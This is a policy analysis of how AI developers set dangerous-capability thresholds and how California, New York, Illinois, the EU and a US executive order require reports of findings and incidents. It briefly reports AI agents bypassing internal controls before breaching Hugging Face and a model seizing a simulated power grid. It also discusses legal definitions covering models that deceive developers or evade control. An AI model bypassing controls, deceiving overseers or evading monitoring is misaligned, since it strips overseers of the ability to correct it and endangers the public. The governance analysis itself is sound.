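Under OpenAI's wording, the model probably reaches the High threshold, because the graduates count as novices, the threat is known, and success has tripled since 2021. OpenAI could object that several hundred deaths fall short of its definition of severe harm, which starts at thousands.

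Under Anthropic's wording, the model may not reach CB-1, because it helps people make the weapon but not deploy it. Google DeepMind would have to estimate how much expected harm the model adds, and that estimate would depend on how many people might attempt such an attack. The same result could therefore require one company to add safeguards before release, but not the other two.

| | OpenAI, High | Anthropic, CB-1 | Google DeepMind, critical level |
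|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets help | Anyone with a basic *relevant* technical background | People with a basic technical background | Actors with low to medium resources |
| Baseline | Tools available in 2021 | No date given | Reference scenarios |
| What the help must achieve | Creating a known threat | Creating or obtaining a weapon, and deploying it | Added expected harm on a severe scale |
| Who decides | Chief executive or delegate | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Internal governance bodies |
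| Must government hear? | No | No | The company aims to share information if the risk is unmitigated and material |

The result depends as much on the baseline as on the model. The same model can triple the success rate compared with 2021 tools but raise it by only half compared with today's. A fixed baseline such as OpenAI's captures small gains that add up across models, which developers would miss if they compared each model only with its predecessor. A current baseline is better for deciding whether restricting a particular model would make anyone safer.

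The upper thresholds also differ. A model that could make a known, regulated pathogen without human help would reach OpenAI's Critical threshold but not CB-2, which covers only new weapons. OpenAI's text would require a halt at Critical, while reaching CB-2 would mostly extend existing protections to more uses.

### Acting on what a developer cannot rule out

Developers sometimes add safeguards because they cannot show that a model is below a threshold. This practice, called precautionary activation, creates a second, lower threshold, which a model reaches when its developer is unsure whether it has crossed the first.

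In July 2025, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and use a computer, as High. The *ChatGPT agent System Card* (2025) says the company did so without definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes the same approach to a programming model released in February 2026, the first that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity.

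In the highest-level case so far, OpenAI announced on 7 August 2026 that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). It had reached that conclusion the night before, based on a few days of test results and expert assessments. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company then began monitoring Astra whenever the model used tools, and kept many Astra workloads paused until they could meet its strictest security rules.

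On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported that further tests had convinced the company that Astra was Critical. In the illustrative tree for AI findings, the evidence had moved from preliminary towards confirmed, although the confirmation came from the developer itself. If OpenAI had waited for these test results, it would have introduced the stricter controls 25 days later.

OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September (OpenAI's *Safety overview*, 2026). The stronger restrictions included stricter isolation and encryption of the model's saved copies (Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold*, 2026). The company limited the most advanced cyber features to a small group of testers (Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, 2026). A model can therefore cross OpenAI's highest threshold and go on sale two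 days later if the company is satisfied with the safeguards.

It is harder to tell whether OpenAI followed its own rule on halting development. Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI had to stop developing a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. It also promised to update the framework before any model reached that level. As of 18 August, OpenAI had not issued the update, and some Astra training and testing was continuing under the new controls. OpenAI could reply that those controls were the required safeguards standard, and that it had not yet confirmed whether Astra was Critical. Outsiders cannot check the first claim against the framework, because it does not describe what a Critical standard would contain.

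Adding safeguards as a precaution has drawbacks. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring increased the computing power used to run its models by about 20% where it was applied. The company also warned that Astra's safeguards might flag legitimate work as misuse, which would affect defenders as well as attackers.

Failing to recognize a dangerous capability can also cause serious harm. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI's chief scientist said this was because the company had underestimated what the model could do.

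Adding safeguards early makes most sense when they are easy to remove and the harm they prevent would be hard to undo. But if developers label every new model High as a precaution, an agency learns little from reports of that label unless the developers also state how likely they think the model is to be above the threshold.

### What a trial with 153 novices could settle

Better evidence can take a long time to gather and still not settle whether a model has reached a capability threshold. According to AiNews, Anthropic acknowledged growing uncertainty about measuring these thresholds, particularly in biology, when it rewrote its policy in February 2026.

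*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports one of the most direct tests so far. Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 novices to use either AI models or the internet alone for laboratory tasks that together resembled producing a virus. On the main measure, completing the workflow, about four people in the AI group succeeded (5.2%), compared with about five in the internet-only group (6.6%).

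So few people finished that one or two more successes would have reversed this result, which on its own looks like no uplift. The researchers also pooled the individual tasks and estimated that AI help made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That range is consistent with the models making novices somewhat less likely to succeed or more than twice as likely.

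Suppose the threshold for "major uplift" is a doubling of success, as in the illustrative tree. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, which fits the published interval, there is about an 85% chance that the models helped and a 13% chance that they at least doubled success. Even if two developers agreed on the data and on this definition, one that adds safeguards at a 10% chance of major uplift would act on this trial, while one that waits for 33%, the mitigation threshold in the earlier cost example, would not.

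A larger trial would help, but researchers would need about 320 people in each group, roughly four times as many as took part, to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%. The models would improve while researchers recruited and trained the participants.

The trial tested models from mid-2025, so it is weak evidence about models from late 2026. It is relevant to ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI released that same summer, but it does not show whether the precaution was necessary. The comparison group also had access to the internet as it was in 2025, whereas OpenAI's threshold uses the tools available in 2021 as its baseline.

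### Attempts to agree on common thresholds

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to set thresholds at which a model's severe risks would be intolerable unless reduced, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. They also agreed to give trusted parties, including their home governments "as appropriate", details too sensitive to publish.

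Under the commitments, all the companies had to have thresholds, but each could choose its own. Nine months later, OpenAI (2025) cited its existing framework when it reported on its progress, though it was already revising that framework's thresholds.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, has worked on common language and methods. Its *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) discusses which risks such frameworks should cover and how to define thresholds for them. In March 2025 its members also agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern. This sharing could warn one developer about a danger another has found, but it does not replace reporting to government, because a company cannot alert hospitals or grid operators with an agency's authority.

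In September 2026, OpenAI called for international standards with "shared definitions of high-quality evidence", as Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks* reported. Later that year, it proposed that all developers show they have sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*.

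OpenAI suggested setting those thresholds by combining other tests with perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. OpenAI's chief scientist conceded that perplexity values are hard to compare between companies and miss gains from step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Outsiders also cannot verify OpenAI's figures, because they come from its internal code. Like a compute threshold, perplexity can at best indicate which models need testing.

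Without common thresholds, one careless developer can affect the precautions that others take. OpenAI's framework allows it to relax its safeguards if a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones, but only if this does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, OpenAI announces the change, and it stays more protective than the rival. Anthropic commits to delaying its most capable models if it has a clear lead, or if all its close competitors have strong safety measures that it has yet to match. Neither condition holds if a company without such measures is close behind, though Anthropic adds that it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too.

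### Who can revise a threshold

Critics object that a company can change its own threshold when a model is about to cross it. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing any model above "medium" risk but would now consider releasing "high risk" models with suitable precautions. The change is smaller than this suggests, because the old rating took safeguards into account, while the new levels describe only the model's capability. Still, AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argued that the new text "isn't much of a commitment" because it does not specify how sure OpenAI must be that its safeguards work.

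Anthropic's policy went through five versions between February and July 2026, one of which, in May, reworded the CB-2 threshold. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* records that the old wording concerned help for moderately resourced teams with expert support, while the new wording requires a model that can replace a world-leading specialist. A model that saved such a team a year of work without replacing the specialist might have crossed the old threshold but would not cross the new one, though Anthropic calls the change a clarification.

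Developers reply that they have to revise quickly because the tests are immature, and some of their experience supports this. Anthropic used to require comprehensive tests every three months, until it found that staff were spending their time on frequent testing instead of developing better methods. OpenAI used to rerun its capability tests on models with safeguards switched on, an approach it now considers flawed. If a law had required either practice in 2023, developers might still have to follow it.

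Both companies have also begun to rely less on fixed lists of safeguards and more on written arguments that a model is safe. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls for such documentation before any further large run of reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. By November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before public release. Written arguments can cover dangers that a fixed list leaves out, but they are harder to compare. Anthropic admits that one party's idea of a good risk assessment may be very different from another's.

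The immaturity of tests is a good reason to replace a bad test or clarify an ambiguous word, but a much weaker reason to let the company that profits from a release raise the threshold late in a model's development. A developer could show which kind of change it is making by classifying its past findings under both the old and new wordings and publishing the differences. If a model would have met the old threshold but doesn't meet the new one, the developer has made the threshold less strict, and someone outside management should have to approve the change.

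Anthropic comes closer to this than OpenAI. Its board has to approve every change to the policy, in consultation with the outside trust. At OpenAI, changes go through the same process as other safety decisions, in which the chief executive makes the final decision unless the board intervenes.

Outside evaluators could check the classifications. In November 2026 OpenAI gave four organisations deep access to its models and systems, partly to meet its commitments under a voluntary White House accord, as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported. They plan to examine whether models behave as intended and whether monitoring detects those that don't. OpenAI still decides whether a model has crossed a capability threshold.

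## What state and European laws require developers to report

In September 2025 California made developers' own thresholds legally binding. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, requires the largest developers to publish a framework describing their thresholds for dangerous capabilities and the safeguards they trigger. If a developer breaks its own framework, the state's Attorney General can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The developer can change the framework but must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

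SB 53 lets developers choose these mitigation thresholds. It sets a reporting threshold, as do newer laws in New York and Illinois, but these reporting thresholds mostly depend on harm that has already happened. The European Union also requires reports of harm, and developers that follow its code of practice submit their test results before releasing a model.

### Fifty people or a billion dollars

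SB 53 applies to anyone who has trained, or started training, a general-purpose model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, counting those used for later modifications. A developer is "large" if it and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in combined revenue in the previous calendar year. Smaller developers must report incidents too, but the civil penalties apply only to large ones.

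The law relies on the term "catastrophic risk". This is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. In that incident, the model must also do one of the following:

- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
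- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The findings at the start of SB 53 do not explain the choice of 50 people. In June 2025 New York's legislature had passed a bill that set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, according to the Transparency Coalition's *Guide to the RAISE Act*. New York switched to California's figures when it amended that law in 2026. Illinois also uses them, as does AEGIS, Anthropic's draft of a federal bill. The number seems to have spread because legislators wanted their laws to match, rather than because each state estimated what level of harm should count.

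California's threshold of 50 people is lower than some developers' own thresholds. OpenAI's definition of severe harm starts at thousands of people, so a model that could help someone kill 200 might pose a catastrophic risk under California law without meeting OpenAI's definition.

Developers applying the same casualty threshold can also disagree, because SB 53 sets no minimum probability. Two developers may agree that an attack would injure 60 people but disagree on whether a one-in-1,000 chance of it is "material".

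One exclusion in the law works much like an uplift test. Information from a model does not count if it is publicly accessible in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model. A developer can therefore claim the exclusion by citing a textbook or a website, but not a rival's chatbot that gives the same instructions.

### What counts as an incident in California

A developer must report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

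- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, or alters or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

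Only the rule on deception can apply before anyone is harmed. In the earlier example, the unreleased model that took over a simulated power grid neither injured nor deceived anyone, so its developer would have no incident to report. If a thief then stole the model's weights, the theft would not count as an incident until someone was injured, perhaps months later.

The deception rule is also hard to apply. The news outlet CNA reported that OpenAI's agents bypassed internal controls before they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. A lawyer deciding whether this was a critical safety incident would have to judge whether the agents had used "deceptive techniques" against OpenAI and whether their behaviour showed a materially increased risk of catastrophe. A developer that didn't want to report the incident could probably find a reason to conclude that it didn't qualify.

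An earlier version of the bill defined "dangerous capabilities" separately. Legislators merged that definition into the definition of catastrophic risk, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

Developers must report an incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The 24-hour rule applies only to events that count as critical safety incidents, so an alarming test result cannot trigger it. The office may pass reports to the federal government, but SB 53 gives it no power to restrict a model.

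### Other ways a finding can reach the state

Large developers must also send the office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of a model. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer chooses, whether or not any harm has occurred.

If the power-grid model's developer uses it to write code, the summary might mention what the model could do if it escaped control. But the assessment concerns the company's own use, so the summary may leave out what a customer or thief could do with the model. A developer that gets a result the day after one summary can also wait three months to report it in the next, about as long as under the 2024 federal proposal.

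A large developer must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results before or when it releases a model, so the state may not learn of a finding until the public does.

The remaining route is through employees. SB 53 protects staff responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents when they report to the Attorney General or a federal authority, if they have reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. They do not have to wait for harm to occur. The law may therefore protect an employee who reports a finding that the company has no duty to report. This safeguard is useful, but it depends on employees being willing to risk their careers, and it does not cover independent researchers.

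### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 went further than SB 53. It required developers to report incidents that showed an increased risk of critical harm (TechRepublic's *RAISE Act*) and banned the release of models that would create an unreasonable risk of such harm (MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate*).

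Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after negotiating changes, and the amendment became law on 27 March 2026, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828*. The amendment (the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*) removed the release ban and adopted SB 53's definitions of catastrophic risk and critical safety incident almost word for word, so New York's incident rule does not cover the power-grid finding either.

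New York's deadline is much shorter than California's 15 days. A developer in New York has 72 hours to report an incident after determining that it has occurred, or after learning enough to reasonably believe that it has. Suppose a developer's logs give it good reason to believe on 1 March that a model escaped its control and caused a fatal accident, and the developer confirms this on 11 March. The New York deadline is 4 March. The California deadline is 26 March if "discovering" an incident means confirming it, or 16 March if having good reason to believe it occurred is enough.

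The New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* describes the state's law as requiring a report whenever the developer reasonably believes an incident has occurred, though the word "or" might lead a developer to wait for its own determination. Illinois's law mentions only reasonable belief, so this ambiguity doesn't arise. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, and it also takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The table includes the reporting rules in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

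| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from determination or reasonable belief | 72 hours from reasonable belief |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | State emergency management agency and Attorney General |
| Internal-use summaries | Every three months, or on a schedule the developer sets | Every three months, or on a schedule the office accepts | Every three months, or on a schedule the agency accepts |
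| First state report on incidents | From 1 January 2027 | From 1 January 2028 | By 1 January 2029 |

New York will charge large developers for its office's costs, which could help it avoid the staff shortages that overwhelmed older reporting systems.

None of the three states has to publish incident figures before 2027, and the figures need not include capability findings. A low total could mean either that few incidents occurred or that developers did not report them.

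### The EU's Model Report

The EU's AI Act has extra rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. As adopted in 2024, the act presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of the US states' figure. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model reaching that threshold, or of learning that it will. The notification only has to show that the model meets the threshold, so it doesn't have to include test results.

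Developers report the test results later, under the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). The Code is voluntary, but signatories have less paperwork and more legal certainty than developers that prove compliance in other ways, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

Before placing a model on the EU market, a signatory sends a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The report must include all test results relevant to understanding the model's systemic risks, along with the elicitation methods and any available reports from outside evaluators. The developer has to judge whether a result is relevant, but doesn't have to judge whether it is serious. The power-grid finding would be in the report even though the model had harmed nobody.

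The Code also requires developers to send at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test. Five samples will usually miss rare successes. If a model produces a working attack plan once in 100 attempts, the samples have about a 5% chance of including one. However, the developer must also send any run that materially helps explain a risk, and the AI Office can ask for a larger sample.

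Signatories update the Model Report as risks evolve, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, so it can also cover capabilities discovered after release. But the AI Office may not receive the report until the model is released. For Astra, that could have been up to 27 days after OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities. If a developer kept such a model for internal use, there would be no release to trigger a report.

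Signatories do have to give the AI Office an earlier, less specific warning, which can come before any test has found a dangerous capability. In their safety frameworks, they must estimate when they will have a model above the highest risk tier that any of their existing models has reached. They must confirm a framework within four weeks of the compute notification and at least two weeks before release, then give the AI Office unredacted access to it within five business days.

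### Risk tiers and the power to restrict a model

The Code's risk tiers work as mitigation thresholds. Signatories must define them by what a model can do, make them measurable, and include at least one tier that the model has not reached. They must also leave a safety margin for weak elicitation, later improvements in the model, and safeguards that might fail. Google DeepMind's alert thresholds include a similar margin.

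A signatory can continue to develop, release or use a model only if it determines that the systemic risks are acceptable. If they are not, it must add safeguards and assess the model again before going ahead. Where necessary, it must also withhold the model, restrict access to it, or recall it. A model in a high tier can still be released if the safeguards make the remaining risk acceptable.

Developers choose the tiers and decide whether the risks are acceptable, so two developers might reach different decisions about the same power-grid model. But each must send the AI Office a detailed justification and state the foreseeable conditions under which it would no longer hold, which gives officials specific claims to challenge.

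The Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. If a Model Report or incident report worries the AI Office, it can request more information or conduct its own evaluation of the model. The Commission can require the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A report to the AI Office can lead to a restriction that the developer opposes, which a report to California's Office of Emergency Services cannot do by itself.

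### Europe's incident deadlines

The AI Act also requires developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the AI Office, as the European Commission (2025) notes in draft guidance. The Code sets a deadline for each type of harm, counted from when the developer learns that its model was involved.

| What happened | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
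| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a violation of fundamental rights | 15 days |

BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes the two shortest deadlines. Developers have more time to report a death than a security breach or a blackout, probably because breaches and blackouts can spread but can still be contained early on.

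Under the EU's code of practice, developers must report an infrastructure disruption if there is reasonable suspicion that their model caused it, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025). A single death is also enough to require a report, whereas California's rule on catastrophic risk concerns incidents with more than 50 casualties. Developers must also report stolen weights within five days, even if nobody has used them, which gives defenders a warning that California's rule would not.

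The Code requires developers to track relevant information before an incident occurs. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains that early signs of an incident are often scattered and may be overwritten before the developer realises what happened. The Code also states that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, which may ease some of the legal fears that keep companies from reporting. According to MLex (2025), the Commission published a standard template for these reports in November 2025.

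### Periodic reports and event reports

These laws require two kinds of report. Periodic reports are due on a schedule or at a release date, and the most complete ones include every relevant result without anyone having to judge its severity. Event reports are due soon after something serious happens, so the company must first decide whether it was serious enough to report. Periodic reports are less likely to omit a serious finding, but they usually arrive later.

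The delay matters more when others will soon have the same capability. In a hypothetical comparison, a quarterly report includes every grave finding, after an average delay of 45 days. An event rule for capabilities covers only 60% of grave findings, but those are reported within three days. The table shows the average warning defenders get per grave finding before a rival has the same capability. Findings reported too late, or never, count as zero.

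| | Rival 180 days behind | Rival 60 days behind |
|---|---|---|
| Quarterly reports only | 135 days | 20 days |
| Event reports only | 106 days | 34 days |
| Both | 160 days | 42 days |

Quarterly reports give more warning than event reports when rivals are far behind, but less when rivals are close. This assumes that the coordinator notices every grave finding in a quarterly report. If its staff overlook half of them, quarterly reports alone give about 68 days of warning when rivals are far behind and 10 days when they are close, less than event reports give in either case.

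The state and European laws do not provide this combination for capabilities. The events they require developers to report mostly involve harm, a security breach or deception, so a finding like the power-grid result can reach government only through a periodic report, a publication or an employee.

### Do harm-based triggers come too late?

With a harm-based trigger, the first report may come after the disaster it should have helped prevent. According to CNA, as of 16 September 2026 the US had no broad legal requirement for developers to publicly disclose alarming capabilities that had not yet caused concrete harm. The sponsor of a federal bill on dangerous AI behaviour called it a "catch-it-early and sound-the-alarm bill".

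One argument for harm-based triggers is that harm is usually easier to establish than capability. Deaths are dated and recorded, whereas a model's test score depends on how well testers draw out its abilities. A prosecutor would struggle to prove that a company should have reported a capability it never looked for. Harm-based rules also produce few false alarms.

But connecting the harm to a model can be difficult. After a chemical attack, investigators might never learn that the attacker had used a chatbot. If they did, the developer would still have to decide whether the chatbot gave expert-level help, whether it materially contributed, and whether the same information was public. These questions about uplift may be harder to answer after an attack than in a controlled study.

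Regulators can also enforce a reporting rule without waiting for harm. For example, a state could require developers to submit the results of specified tests within two weeks, whether or not they planned to release the model. An official could check that a developer ran the tests and submitted the results on time without judging how dangerous the results are. Whoever received the results would need expert staff to judge their severity, but few companies train models at this scale. Harm-based reports would still be needed for dangers the tests did not cover.

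## Claude Mythos Preview and the classified threshold that followed

In early 2026 Anthropic found that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, could discover and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. The company told US officials, kept the model off general sale and gave it to selected defenders. The case is close to a natural test of early warning, because officials learned of a serious finding before any known attack, although no federal rule seems to have required the company to tell them. Eight weeks after the public announcement, President Trump signed an order for a classified threshold. Within a month of the order, his administration had forced one model offline and slowed the release of another.

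### What Anthropic found and whom it told

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), announced on 7 April, describes a few weeks of testing in which Claude Mythos Preview identified thousands of previously unknown flaws, many of them critical, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It found nearly all of them without human guidance. One, in the security-focused operating system OpenBSD, had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Another, in the video software FFmpeg, was in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times.

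These skills came from general improvements in the model rather than from special training in hacking, according to Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*. Other developers were pursuing the same improvements, so they could expect to reach the same capability, perhaps without aiming for it.

An Anthropic official told Nextgov (*Anthropic's Glasswing initiative raises questions for US cyber operations*, 2026) that the company briefed senior officials on the model's offensive and defensive uses before any external release. Those briefed included CISA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that tests AI models. The official said the company wanted to involve government early in discussions of what the model could do, where the risks were and how the company was managing them.

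Neither account gives a date. Anthropic's partners had been using the model for several weeks by 7 April, so if the official was right, the briefings probably began by mid-March. Platformer reports only that Anthropic briefed officials before it launched Project Glasswing, so some companies may have had the model before the government knew about it.

About two weeks before the announcement, a misconfigured publishing system also exposed to the public a draft blog post that warned of the model's hacking abilities. Attackers could now know about the capability, so Anthropic could rely only on their not having the model.

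No rule then in force seems to have required the briefings. The federal instruction to collect test results had ended when Executive Order 14110 was revoked. Under California's law, the finding would at most have appeared in a later summary to a state office. The EU's code ties its report to a release on the European market, and Anthropic did not plan a general release. The company had an agreement with NIST, which the Congressional Research Service describes as giving the institute access to major new models before and after their public release. That agreement was voluntary, and its wording poorly fits a model the developer means to withhold.

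Anthropic therefore decided for itself that the finding was serious enough to report. The decision was clear-cut, so the case is little guide to what a company would do with a less alarming result. Anthropic also had unusual reasons both to seek officials' goodwill and to distrust them. The Pentagon had labelled the company a "supply chain risk" after it refused to let its tools be used for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and Anthropic was challenging the label in court.

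Anthropic offered to help officials evaluate the model, but Platformer could not determine whether they accepted. In the 2024 proposal's first worked example, CISA repeats the developer's test before escalating the report. If no US agency repeated Anthropic's tests before April, officials had to rely on the company's own assessment of how dangerous the model was.

### Giving the model to defenders first

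Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model to eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It offered them up to $100 million in usage credits. For many unfixed flaws, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash, a string of characters that can later prove what the company knew without revealing it now. By early June the programme had grown to roughly 200 partners in more than 15 countries, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*.

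The value of this head start depends on when others catch up. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, told Platformer in April that models with published weights would match the leading ones at finding flaws in about six months. OpenAI, a rival company, needed less time. By mid-June, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation, sceptics were pointing out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was on par with Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks.

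In the illustrative tree for AI findings, Mythos Preview would count as high harm and major uplift, with a short time until others caught up. With only the developer's own tests, the outcome would be "report in full". Once a second team got a similar result, the outcome would become "act now", which includes restricting the model. Anthropic's choices were close to this, though no rule connected them.

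Defenders then found it harder to fix flaws than to find them. In a later post on expanding the programme, Anthropic described verifying, disclosing and patching flaws as the new bottleneck. As a hypothetical example, if a model finds 5,000 flaws and maintainers can check and fix 100 a week, they need almost a year, so six months' warning would leave about half the flaws unfixed. An earlier report would help in that case, but so would more people to write patches, and the model itself can write some of them.

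The restricted release also gave Anthropic wide discretion over which organisations could fix their software first. The company held details of unfixed flaws in products that most of the world uses, which made it a more attractive target for thieves. A government coordinator would face the same choice of recipients and be just as attractive a target, but its officials would have to answer to Congress if they left out small water utilities, for example.

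### The UK test

The UK AI Security Institute published independent evidence in April, in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on the institute's expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. The institute also ran a harder test, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that it estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, and it did so in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

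Three successes in ten attempts give only a rough estimate of the success rate, with a 95% confidence interval from about 7% to 65%. Testers who make fewer attempts may miss the capability entirely. If the true rate is 30%, a tester has a 70% chance of seeing no successes in one attempt and a 17% chance of seeing none in five. The institute allowed 100 million tokens per attempt and later found that no model finished the simulation on fewer than 30 million, so a tester who set a limit below 30 million would have recorded no completions. A threshold worded as "can complete the simulation" would have to state both the number of attempts and the token limit.

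The simulation was easier than a real attack, partly because it had no active defenders and the model was not penalized for actions that would have set off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own once it had access to them, but could not determine whether it could do the same to well-defended ones. The model failed a second simulation, built around industrial control systems, but it got stuck in the ordinary office network, so the failure is weak evidence of how skilled it is with industrial equipment.

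This is strong enough evidence for a report to government. It is weaker evidence for keeping the model from the public, because much of the danger depends on how many important systems are as poorly defended as the simulated one. Iran had just hacked US water and energy utilities, which suggests that some important systems are that poorly defended.

Sceptics argued that Anthropic had exaggerated the danger, since OpenAI launched the comparable GPT-5.5 and no catastrophe followed. But a few weeks without a disaster is weak evidence, particularly while defenders are patching. GPT-5.5's similar benchmark results do count against the idea that Mythos Preview was unique. In February, the AI Security Institute estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete had been doubling every 4.7 months. It later reported that both Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 substantially exceeded that trend,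 though it did not know whether a new, faster trend had begun. On this evidence, the alarm was justified but should have been about a whole generation of models.

### What Executive Order 14409 provides

Trump signed the order on 2 June. Published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), it gave officials 60 days, until 1 August, to develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities and to set the threshold for a "covered frontier model". Anthropic later wrote that it had worked with the government for ten weeks on the approach behind the order, which would put the start at about 21 April.

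The order assigns "such a determination" to the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), in consultation with the National Cyber Director, CISA's director and others. Grammatically, the phrase refers to the choice of threshold. Critics and commentators have read it as also covering the decision on whether each model qualifies. That reading is plausible because a separate clause lets developers ask the government whether a model under development qualifies, without naming anyone else to answer.

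Under a voluntary framework, developers can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to "other trusted partners". This period comes before the restricted release, not the public one. Developers and officials then choose the trusted partners together.

An earlier draft reportedly set 90 days. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) notes more generally that the White House reportedly edited the order in response to industry concerns. If Stamos was right that defenders had about six months, a 30-day review would use a sixth of that time before any company could start patching, and a 90-day review would use half. Federal agencies could protect their own systems in the meantime, but they don't own most critical infrastructure. However, evaluators who need many attempts and large token budgets may not finish in 30 days.

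The order also creates a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, led by the Treasury with the NSA and CISA. Its job is to coordinate the search for flaws, confirm them, and help decide which to patch first. Participation is voluntary for AI companies and infrastructure operators. This addresses the patching problem that Mythos Preview exposed, though the Congressional Research Service notes that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for it. The clearinghouse takes in flaws in particular programs. For a finding about a model's capabilities, such as that it can break into water utilities, the order sets no reporting deadline and names no office to receive the report. A developer with such a finding can ask for a designation but is not required to disclose it.

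The NSA brings expertise to the role, but it also has a conflict of interest. It defends US systems and breaks into foreign ones, and Nextgov notes that agencies are known to stockpile ways of exploiting flaws. Morgan Adamski, a former executive director of US Cyber Command, expects a debate over which flaws to use and which to fix. Three days after the order, Trump told national security agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available to their own staff. An agency that has its own uses for a dangerous capability might set the threshold low to get early access to more models, or it might be slow to share what it learns from them.

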